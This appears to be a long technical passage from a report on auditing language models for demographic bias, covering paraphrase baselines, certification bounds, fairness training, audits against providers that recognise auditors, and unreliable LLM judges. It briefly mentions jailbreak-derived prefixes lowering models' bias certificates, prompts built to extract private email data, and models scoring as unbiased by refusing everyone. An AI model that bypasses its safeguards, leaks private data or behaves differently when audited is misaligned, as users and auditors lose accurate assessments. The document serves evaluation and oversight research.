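An odds ratio of 1.63 is a much smaller effect than a sixfold difference. If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, for example, they would refer about 29% of Black unhoused patients.

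Illness itself can also act as a label. A study in *Nature Health* had models write stories about characters with stigmatised conditions such as schizophrenia, depression and AIDS. According to Geekweek Interia's *ChatGPT i Claude dyskryminują chorych. Naukowcy odkryli przyczynę* (2026), the models were 13 to 17 times more likely to give a story a bad ending if the character was ill, although human participants showed more bias than the models. This is only indirect evidence about medical advice, because an illness is a natural reason for a sad story. More directly, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a stigmatising detail in real emergency records moved some high-risk patients down the queue.

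### What else changes when the label changes

Levartovsky and colleagues argue that their controlled cases show the differences are due solely to the patients' demographics. They acknowledge that they did not test how sensitive the models were to the wording of the prompt. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that nobody can attribute the differences solely to demographics without such a test.

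The argument comes from the theory of causal inference. A tester wants to change one variable, such as the patient's sex, but can only do so by editing text. The tester can indicate that a patient is a woman in many ways, such as replacing "he" with "she", adding the word "female" or changing a name. Each edit also changes which tokens the model reads, how common the phrases are and the sentence structure. The edit is therefore a compound treatment, which combines the variable of interest with a particular wording.

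This would not matter if every wording produced the same answer, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. Language models violate it, since harmless rewording can change their answers. If an answer changes when the patient's sex is swapped, the cause may therefore be the patient's sex, the new words, or both.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) put sentence openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA questions. Across six models and six openings, 20.3% of answers differed from the answer without an opening. This figure combines any demographic bias with confusion, random sampling and sensitivity to wording, because the study has no comparison with harmless edits. The code added the same kind of opening to every question, so one case described a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman", and another question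 was about statistics and had no patient to describe. The models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers could have changed by chance.

### The paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues propose a control for tests that swap the patient's sex. The tester also paraphrases the original text and measures how much the answers change after each edit. The change caused by paraphrasing is the paraphrase baseline, and only a larger change from the swap counts as evidence that the model reacts to sex in particular.

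The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the demographic swap does. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on whether a patient needed a visit rose from 5% to 13%. A mismatch would therefore make the swap look harmless if the paraphrase were much heavier, or biased if it were much lighter.

To match the size of the paraphrase's edits to the swap's, they count the tokens the swap inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original. This share is the target for the paraphrase. GPT-5.2 then writes a paraphrase, receives a measurement of how much it changed, and tries again up to 50 times until the share is within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt comes that close, they keep the closest one that does not exceed the target.

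In one example, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her sex changes one of 58 tokens (1.7%). The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

The simplest comparison uses flip rates, but these miss any change that does not alter the final answer. Suppose a model's probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85% when the patient's sex changes. The likeliest answer is still "yes", so the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of answer probabilities P and Q, with M = ½(P + Q) as their average,

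JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives a divergence of about 0.021. If the paraphrase lowers the probability only to 90%, its divergence is about 0.007.

For each case i, the test subtracts one from the other:

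Δᵢ = JSD(original, sex swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

In this example, Δ is 0.014. Yang and colleagues average Δ over all N cases and ask whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain:

t = mean(Δ) / (s/√N)

Here s is the standard deviation of Δ. In a large sample, a t above about 1.65 would occur less than 5% of the time if the swap had no larger effect than the paraphrase. For flip rates, they redraw the cases at random many times and count how often the swap fails to flip more answers than the paraphrase.

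They first applied this to 919 MedQA questions about diagnosis, after removing those in which sex was medically relevant. The two models were small open-weight ones that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Answers changed by sex swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B version, based on Qwen3 | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70B version, based on Llama | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

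The 14.9% and 14.1% at the start of the paper come from the smaller model. The larger model's output did change slightly more with the patient's sex than with a paraphrase, and the test on probabilities also showed this difference (p = 0.016). The difference was about one percentage point in both models, but it may have been easier to detect in the larger one because rewording generally affected its output less.

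The divergence test needs token probabilities, so a user with only query access would usually have to compare flip rates or estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

### The re-analysis of MedPerturb

Gourabathina and three other researchers released the MedPerturb benchmark in 2025. Its questions are of the same kinds as those in the triage study described earlier: whether a patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs resources such as laboratory tests. In their original analysis, the researchers concluded that changes of gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts.

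Yang and colleagues repeated it with a paraphrase baseline. They used 100 cases, which were either cancer summaries written by GPT-4 or health questions from Reddit. They made four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing all mention of it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and making the language more colourful. Combining these edits with three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Because there were so many tests, they required a p-value below about 0.004, at which chance alone should produce fewer than one false positive in 120.

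Only five tests passed, all involving colourful language and the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and none concerned gender. On the question of whether patients could manage at home, colourful language flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did. This fits the triage study, where tone also had a large effect.

Repeating the same question averages out random sampling but not the effect of wording, so it is not an adequate substitute for a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to each prompt and found that the edit changed the answers more than random sampling did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two for the gender swap on Llama-3.1-70B. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests also use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.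 The result still matters for studies such as *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which ran each prompt 25 times on Chinese models.

A test that almost never finds anything could be too strict, so Yang and colleagues tried it on two cases whose results they could predict. In the positive control, they swapped the gender terms and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline. In the negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect and the fifth barely crossed the 5% threshold.

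These controls show that the method detects a very large effect and rarely raises a false alarm, but not that it would detect a moderate bias in 100 cases. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that flip rates were very unlikely to reveal a moderate effect, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence usually revealed it. An audit that compares only flip rates and finds no bias is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

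### Size and direction

The method did find gender bias in a different task. Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B real biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. They measured the model's score for "professor" minus its score for "nurse", swapped the gender terms, and measured it again. They then fitted

change in score = β × d + error

where d is +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. If the model is merely unstable, increases and decreases cancel and β is close to zero. In 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for Qwen3-8B and −0.49 for Qwen3-32B, with a negligible probability that chance produced either.

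The bias would matter most when the model is undecided about a biography, where a β of −0.49 lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few biographies are that ambiguous, so the swap flipped Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

The divergence tests could miss a bias of this kind because they measure the size of the change in the answers, not its direction. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 50% chance of a visit. Describing the patients as women lowers everyone's chance to 45%, while paraphrasing their messages raises it to 55% for half of them and lowers it to 45% for the rest. Both edits move every probability by five points, so the average Δ is zero and the test detects no difference. Yet only describing the patients as women reduces their visits overall.

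This may also affect the re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age passed the test against paraphrases. But that test ignored the direction of the shifts, so an average shift of this size could still be a real preference. Yang and colleagues did not run the regression on DiscrimEval because its scenarios compare every group with a single reference person.

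The direction of the differences in the Mount Sinai study also helps distinguish bias from random instability. Random instability would send some high-income patients for extra scans and deny scans to other high-income patients, but it would not produce a difference between income groups across 1,000 cases and nine models. Résumé audits that count which candidate a model favours can distinguish the two in the same way.

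If adding a demographic label to a case consistently shifts a model's answers in one direction, that is still not conclusive evidence of bias. In a test on pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, Yang and colleagues added the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." For all eight demographic groups, this significantly shifted the average probability that the model would deny treatment. Since an irrelevant sentence can evidently push answers in one direction, a demographic label might do so simply by making the text longer.

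Comparing one label with another avoids most of this problem. "High-income" and "low-income" add about the same amount of text, but the Mount Sinai team found more scans for high-income patients and less testing for low-income ones. The gastroenterology results are also somewhat harder to dismiss. If adding any label raised mental health referrals, every labelled group should show the increase, but Levartovsky and colleagues highlight transgender patients and those of low socioeconomic status. A stronger design would also compare demographic labels with neutral ones of the same length, such as "left-handed".

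### What the null results leave open

Finding no more flips than the paraphrase baseline does not prove that a model is fair. For the smaller model on MedQA, the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 percentage points for the excess flips. The data are therefore compatible with no effect of sex, but also with an effect that changes about three answers in every hundred.

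The MedPerturb sample is much smaller, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" in 99 of the 100 cases when asked whether the patient needed further resources. Because the model almost always gave the same answer, its flip rates are almost uninformative. Both Llama models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models that clinics can buy in late 2026.

Paraphrases can alter the meaning of a medical text, which makes the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect. The problem is worst for the tone edits, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. To match a very colourful version of the sneezing message, GPT-5.2 expanded the original into a long, formal request. Where the patient had asked whether she should be worried, the paraphrase added "or consider this urgent", which might reasonably change a triage model's answer. The problem is less serious for the gender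 edits, because they were small and 98% of their paraphrases closely matched the target length.

The re-analyses also cover only some attributes. Yang and colleagues tested sex, race and age, but not income, housing or sexual orientation, which account for many of the disparities in the Mount Sinai and gastroenterology studies. The evidence on each side therefore mostly concerns different attributes. The evidence for a specific sensitivity to sex in medical questions is weak, at least for the models tested. There is considerably stronger evidence for an effect of income, although none of these studies compared it with the effect of a matched paraphrase.

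Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Same child, different risk* that systematic reviews have reported gender bias in 93.7% of studies of medical language models and racial or ethnic bias in 90.9%. These percentages are hard to interpret because such studies have typically lacked a baseline for general sensitivity, as Yang and colleagues point out.

Even without bias, general instability would concern a clinic. If harmless rewording changes 14% of a model's answers, some patients get the wrong advice because of how they happened to write. Telling bias from instability matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because a majority vote over several wordings can reduce general instability but would not remove a consistent preference for one group.

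### When a different answer is right

Neither the label studies nor the paraphrase test can show whether a difference is improper. Some differences are plainly correct, because sex affects which conditions a patient can have. Others are plainly wrong, such as those based on discredited claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds, which commercial models repeated in earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues.

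Differences in how common a disease is are an intermediate case. Wang and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one attribute, and the prompt stated that all other conditions were equal. The test covered six areas, such as diet, sleep and family history. When the children differed in household income, the models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. Instability cannot explain this agreement, but prejudice is not necessarily the cause. Low income is one of the most reliable predictors of childhood obesity, and wording the question as "which child" encourages the model to pick one.

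The right answer depends on what the label adds to the rest of the case. Household income is useful information about a child's risk if a doctor knows nothing else, but it adds less if the doctor already knows the child's diet, activity and family history. Treating income as a risk in itself may then double-count those factors. A model that relies on population patterns may also apply a statistic from the wrong population. When comparing urban and rural children, Western models tended to name the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, possibly because the pattern differs between countries.

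Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, offer a more practical rule, which sorts pairs of prompts into three classes. A pair is "invariant" if both people should get the same response, "dependent" if the response requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either treatment is acceptable. Anyone who labels a pair dependent must name the specific content that should differ. By this rule, a clinic could justify telling a low-income patient about cheaper medicines, but not ordering fewer scans for the same injury. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements can be disputed, and they developed their labelling policy with domain experts.

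### Training a model to ignore irrelevant attributes

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used these classes to train a model for counterfactual invariance, meaning that its response should not depend on attributes irrelevant to the request. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male).

They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and trained it on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person. The resulting model treated the groups almost identically but was not very helpful. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a second model, called a reward model, scores several of the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers became more helpful, but the gaps between groups grew.

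The reward model was part of the cause, because it scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Ordinary training compares only answers to the same prompt, so it does not measure whether the two people in a pair get equally good responses.

The most obvious remedy is to penalise the model whenever the two prompts lead to different next-token probabilities. This worked well on yes-or-no tests, but in longer answers the model still inserted remarks about the person's group. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as a different pronoun.

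The method that scored best on longer answers compares their quality instead. Let x be the prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, with y and y′ as the model's answers to each. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and let τ rewrite an answer so that it refers to the other person. Training then tries to reduce

L = ½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

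while still rewarding good answers. The first bracket asks whether the man's answers, reworded for a woman, would score as well under her prompt as her own do. Suppose hers average 6.0 and his reworded ones average 5.0. The difference of 1.0 suggests that the model is writing something different for women. If the reward model adds two points to everything under her prompt, both averages rise equally and the difference stays at 1.0. Comparing her score under her prompt with his under his would not have this protection.

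Three language models judged whether the longer answers kept the same substance, tone and assumed ability, and whether they commented needlessly on the person's group. Ordinary training scored worst on all four criteria, and the new method scored best. Its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary comments and disclaimers. In a further test that mixed all three classes of prompt, applying the method only to invariant pairs preserved the quality of responses that should depend on demographics.

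All four remedies that Demir and colleagues tested slowed the growth of the gaps, but none prevented it. Part of the evidence for this growth comes from DiscrimEval, a benchmark on which Yang and colleagues found that changing demographics affected Llama 3.1 no more than paraphrasing did. Some of the growth on that benchmark may therefore be increased sensitivity to wording in general. The comparison of reward scores is more specific to demographics, because after ordinary training the model's answers for each group scored better under that group's prompt than the other group's reworded answers did.

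The experiments cover one small model and two attributes, which don't include income, housing or sexual orientation. The training requires access to the model's weights, as does editing activations in hiring models.

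## What a sample of tests can and cannot establish

A user with query access can use test results to bound a model's failure rate without knowing how the model works. If 300 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the user can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1% of cases of the same kind. Comparing failure rates between two groups often takes thousands of cases per group. Either result applies only to the kind of cases sampled, provides little information about the most damaging input, and depends on the judgement of whoever marks the answers.

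### From test results to a bound

Suppose the clinic draws 300 of its patients' messages at random, gives each one to the model once, and finds no wrong answers. The true failure rate p may not be zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If p were 3%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.01%.

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, turns this reasoning into an exact bound. With k failures in n independent tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%:

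Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n,i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

With no failures, only the first term remains:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Bounds computed this way lie above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. One failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. If n tests produce no failures, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000.

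The clinic's example guarantee was that the model would agree with a majority of physicians on at least 93% of messages. If the model agreed on every test message, 42 messages would be enough to support that guarantee. If it disagreed on 5% of them, the clinic would need about 480.

The tests have to be independent. A hundred messages in three wordings each do not count as 300 tests, because a model that fails on one wording of a message is more likely to fail on the others. In the worst case they count as only 100, which gives a bound of 3%. Randomness in how the model generates its answers does not make the tests dependent. If the clinic tests each message once, the bound covers the chance of a wrong answer to a random message, including errors due to that randomness.

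The tester also has to report every test. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If a provider ran twenty such sets of tests and published only the best, the chance that at least one set had no failures would be about 63%.

Even a correct bound on the overall failure rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose one message in 200 is in Polish, and the model gets all of those wrong and the rest right. A sample of 300 messages has a 22% chance of containing no Polish, in which case the clinic would report a failure rate below 1%. The report would be true, since the overall rate is 0.5%, but the clinic would not have found that the model fails on every Polish message.

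The bound can also stop applying when the mix of messages changes, for example during a flu epidemic. If no kind of message becomes more than three times as common as in the sample, the failure rate can at most triple, so a bound of 1% becomes 3%. No such limit applies when somebody searches for failures. For example, the automated attacker used on medical questions chose inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

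### Why comparing groups takes more tests

A gap between two groups is harder to measure than a failure rate near zero, because both groups' rates have sampling errors. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap Δ between acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/Δ²

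For acceptance rates of 49% and 51%, this gives

n = 7.85 × 0.4998/0.0004 ≈ 9,800

or 19,600 cases in all. A one-point gap would take four times as many, whereas a ten-point gap would take only about 390 per group. Finding no significant gap does not prove equality either. With 9,800 cases per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap still extends 1.4 points in each direction.

Counterfactual pairs require far fewer tests because the two candidates in a pair differ only in the attribute being tested. If a model decides differently for the two candidates in a share s of pairs, detecting a gap of size Δ takes about 7.85 × (s − Δ²)/Δ² pairs. In the hiring audit, GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions in 7.4% of pairs, and at that rate detecting a two-percentage-point gap takes about 1,440 pairs.

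To check for equal opportunity, the clinic must compare miss rates between groups, and testing pairs cannot replace that comparison. If the model misses about 10% of urgent cases, detecting a two-percentage-point difference between age groups takes about 3,500 urgent cases per group. If only 10% of patients under thirty need a visit, the clinic would have to collect about 35,000 of their messages and find out which patients actually needed one. Few clinics could do this for one age group, let alone for every combination of age, sex and income.

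### A certificate for bias in written answers

LLMCert-B, the method by Chaudhary and colleagues whose formula appeared in the opening section, applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to open-ended text. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. The tester specifies a counterfactual set of prompts, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.
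2. A program draws a fixed number of tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and puts the resulting nonsense in front of both prompts.
3. The model answers each prompt separately.
4. A checker compares the answers and returns 0 if it finds no bias and 1 if it does.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with 50 different prefixes and computes a two-sided 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

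Each certificate takes one or two minutes. Chaudhary and colleagues computed them for 250 unfinished sentences about professions, varying gender, and for 48 statements of stereotypes, varying race. For the professions, the average interval of every model ran from 0.92 or 0.93 up to 1.0. The stereotypes separated the models more clearly:

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Average interval with random prefixes |
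|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.93–1.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 97.5% | 0.79–0.96 |
| Vicuna 13B | 88.7% | 0.71–0.92 |

With 50 samples, the lower confidence limit can be at most 0.93, since 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 both reached this maximum, but the test could not rule out bias in up to 7% of cases. Using 300 samples would raise the maximum to 0.988. The averages can also hide a prompt on which a model does badly. At 95% confidence, up to about 12 of 250 intervals can be expected to miss the true value.

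Random tokens fairly test whether a model ignores noise, but patients and job applicants do not write like that. Chaudhary and colleagues also drew prefixes from distributions based on known methods of bypassing safety training. This sharply lowered the bounds for several models, including some that had done almost perfectly with random prefixes. The models and questions were the same, so a certificate cannot be interpreted without knowing the distribution behind it. Even the certificates based on bypass methods do not bound a model's performance on the worst prefix.

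The certificate also does not measure whether the answers are useful. Some models received high bounds partly by refusing to respond, because a model that refuses everyone equally counts as unbiased under this test.

### Specifying other properties

Writing a separate test program for each property can lead to mistakes, such as prompts that are not independent. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing these tests. A Lumos program describes the possible situations as a graph, in which the points are, for example, questions or objects on a road, and the lines connect those that belong together. The program picks a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt and passes the model's answer to a checker. It repeats this with independent draws and computes a confidence interval, for instance by the Clopper–Pearson method. A random path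 through a graph of related questions can also specify a whole conversation.

One specification covered driving advice from Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. In scenes with a right turn in the rain, the probability of a safe and correct answer was at most 10%, with high confidence. Under another specification, Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it. Such statistical bounds can be very informative when they show a high failure rate, because a more precise estimate is then unnecessary. The second result also used a tool that bounds all the answers a model might give to one prompt, which is a technique of mathematical proof.

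In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) use RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to estimate a model's robustness, which they define as the share of small random edits to a text that leave the model's classification unchanged. They made up to 1,000 versions of each sentence by replacing words with similar ones, and recorded the model's confidence in the second most likely label. RoMA fits a normal curve to these scores and uses it to estimate how often the second label would overtake the first. The curve can give an estimate for rare failures that a simple count might miss, but only if the scores follow it.

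The two models tested were versions of BERT, a much smaller language model with 110 million parameters. They judged whether film reviews were positive, and kept the right label for 97.2% and 96.6% of word replacements. The scores followed a normal curve for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. The scores for typing errors did not follow a normal curve even after a mathematical transformation, so the usual guarantee did not apply. There were few enough possible typing errors to test them all, and the models kept the right label for 94.6% and 93.8% of them, very close to the estimates from a sample.

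RoMA works without the model's weights, but it needs confidence scores, which the leading providers no longer return for reasoning models. A clinic using one of those models would have to count how many answers change when the input is edited instead. It would also need to check that the edits preserve the meaning, since words with similar numerical representations can have opposite meanings.

### Audits with fewer queries

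Random sampling uses many queries on cases that reveal little about the gap between groups. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which uses small stand-in models, called surrogates, to choose the most informative cases.

BAFA measures a gap in ranking quality between two groups. Suppose a model gives each online comment a score for how toxic it is. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, and the quantity of interest is

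ΔAUC = AUC(group 0) − AUC(group 1)

The auditor needs a pool of cases with known correct labels and groups, and first has the model score a small, balanced selection. The auditor then trains two surrogate models to approximate those scores, pushing one towards the largest gap between groups that still fits the scores and the other towards the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor next has the original model score the cases on which the surrogates differ most, retrains both surrogates, and repeats until the interval is narrow enough.

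In a test on about 50,000 comments, BAFA brought the average error below 0.02 with 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced by group. On biographies scored by GPT-4.1-mini, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. Hartmann and colleagues describe the overall reduction in queries as about an order of magnitude. The 41-fold reduction on comments comes from a favourable case, because the audited model was a version of BERT, like the surrogates, and the researchers had deliberately given it a large gap of about 0.14.

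The fivefold reduction in queries with GPT-4.1-mini is a better guide for someone auditing a commercial model. But the true gap there was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 is large in comparison. BAFA did worse than random sampling for the first 100 or so queries. With a looser target of 0.05, it needed 148 queries instead of 212, a small reduction given that it also has to train two surrogates repeatedly.

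BAFA also gives up the main advantage of random sampling, an interval with a known confidence level. Its interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time on the comments, but less often on the biographies. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise treating the interval as a practical indication, not a guarantee, when the surrogate and the audited model are of different kinds. BAFA suits an auditor who wants to check often and cheaply for a large disparity and can follow up an alarming result with a random sample.

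### When the provider recognises the audit

All these methods assume that a provider answers an auditor's prompts the same way it answers other users' prompts. A provider that recognises an auditor could give fairer answers only during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on similar behaviour outside language models. According to the report, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up.

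Hiding a small disparity takes very few false answers. Each one can change a group's acceptance rate by one divided by the size of the group. If the true gap is d, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group has n_min cases, the provider must change at least

m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. In an audit of 400 cases, half from each group, two false answers can hide a gap one point above the limit.

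An auditor can try to catch this with canaries, which are cases whose true answer it already knows, perhaps because it asked earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers and cannot recognise any of the k canaries, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 20 canaries among the 400 cases, the auditor has only a 9.5% chance of detecting two false answers. If the provider had to falsify 20 answers, the chance would be 64%.

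Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that forces a dishonest provider to falsify more answers. The provider must answer a much larger set of cases than the auditor intends to use. The auditor then retrieves the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides its selection from the provider. Because the provider cannot tell which cases the auditor will use, it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing.

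This works only if a regulator can make the provider take part. Canaries are also harder to use with language models than with the yes-or-no classifiers in the paper's analysis. A language model's answers sometimes change for reasons other than dishonesty, so the auditor would first have to measure how often that happens.

Auditors can instead make their queries look like ordinary ones. Paired résumé audits probably do this badly, since thousands of near-identical applications with different names are easy to spot. Real cases from hospitals or employers would stand out less, but each organisation has few of them and may not be allowed to share them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such organisations audit a model together, using a system called AUDITOPUS.

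Each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases from each of two groups, A and B, and the number of positive decisions in each. Adding up the counts over all auditors gives

Gap = (positives in A)/(cases in A) − (positives in B)/(cases in B)

which is exactly what one auditor with all the cases would have found. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would not work, because a hospital with very few patients from one group can get an extreme figure by chance.

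AUDITOPUS defends against an auditor who secretly works for the provider and reports invented counts, but it does not itself stop the provider from treating auditors differently. Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider cannot distinguish auditors' private cases from normal traffic. This is plausible if the cases are real and come through ordinary accounts, but the provider may know which accounts belong to auditors.

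The defence relies on the auditors reporting in many rounds. An honest auditor draws cases at random from the same collection each time, so its figures should stay roughly steady. A dishonest one keeps adjusting its figures to cancel what the others have found. AUDITOPUS compares each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones. If the auditor's past rate of positive decisions is p and it now reports s positives in m cases, the deviation is

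z = (s − mp)/√(mp(1 − p))

The system does this for both groups' positive rates and for the mix of groups. It then takes the largest deviation, S, caps it at 8, and gives the report a weight of 1/(1 + S)². Suppose an auditor has reported 50% positives so far and then reports 150 positives out of 150. The deviation is about 12, which is capped at 8, so the report gets 1/81 of its normal weight.

Biswas and colleagues tested the AUDITOPUS defence with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, using Llama-3.1-8B to predict people's occupations from biographies. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass as fair in 97% of runs. With AUDITOPUS, they succeeded in 3%, all involving the model closest to passing, where a small shift is enough to change the verdict.

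The dishonest auditors in these tests did not cooperate. An auditor who reported a steady set of false figures from the first round would also pass this check. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade defences based on past behaviour, but argue that such an attacker could no longer adapt its figures to cancel the honest ones. That limits the damage one attacker can do, but would be less reassuring if there were several.

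### When the judge makes mistakes

A bound on the failure rate is really a bound on how often the checker reports a failure. Since few users can pay people to mark thousands of answers, the checker is often another language model, known as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how its mistakes affect the result. Let R be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is then

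R_measured = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

Suppose the clinic's model fails on 5% of messages. If the judge flags 80% of failures and 5% of good answers, the measured failure rate is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 8.75%. If the judge misses 40% of failures and raises no false alarms, the measured rate is 3%. Running more tests narrows the confidence interval around the measured rate but does not correct the judge's errors.

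The remedy is to have people mark a small random sample as well, use it to estimate the judge's two error rates, and correct for them. The estimates are uncertain too, so the method by Feng and colleagues demands a lower measured failure rate before it certifies a model. Suppose the clinic wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. It has 300 answers marked by people, including 30 failures, and can have a judge mark 10,000 more. Applying their formula gives these thresholds:

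| Evidence | Highest estimated failure rate that still passes |
|---|---|
| 300 human marks alone | 7.2% |
| With a judge that flags 80% of failures and 5% of good answers | 6.8% |
| With a judge that flags 90% of failures and 1% of good answers | 8.5% |

The weaker judge adds 10,000 cases but makes the test slightly worse than the human marks alone, because 300 human marks are too few to estimate its error rates precisely enough. The better judge clearly improves the test. Feng and colleagues derive the general condition for a judge to be worth using, and in their experiments they find a large difference between estimating its error rates and knowing them exactly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces this uncertainty by adding limits on how bad the judge can be. This introduces a small bias, and it helps most when human marks are scarce.

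Fairness tests require the judge's error rates for each group separately. Suppose a model fails on 5% of cases in both groups and the judge catches 80% of failures in both, but wrongly flags 5% of good answers about one group and 8% about the other. The measured failure rates are then 8.75% and 11.6%, a gap of almost three points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

A judge's error rates can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked models to decide whether records of AI agents at work complied with a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three people checked that its meaning had not changed. The researchers also repeated the original prompt several times to measure random variation.

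Three of the four small judges changed significantly more verdicts when the policy was reworded than when the same prompt was repeated. Restructuring the policy's sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, the largest effect, and moving its exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts involved clear cases and a policy with the same meaning. A deliberately more lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of the judges' verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so they were not ignoring the policy.

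GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, changed no more verdicts after rewording than when the same wording was repeated. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases. Most of these changes were probably random variation, which is less serious than a consistent effect of wording. The ranking of the judges also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four small judges under one policy and the least stable under another. A clinic should therefore measure a judge's error rates with the exact instructions it will use, and again if it changes a sentence.

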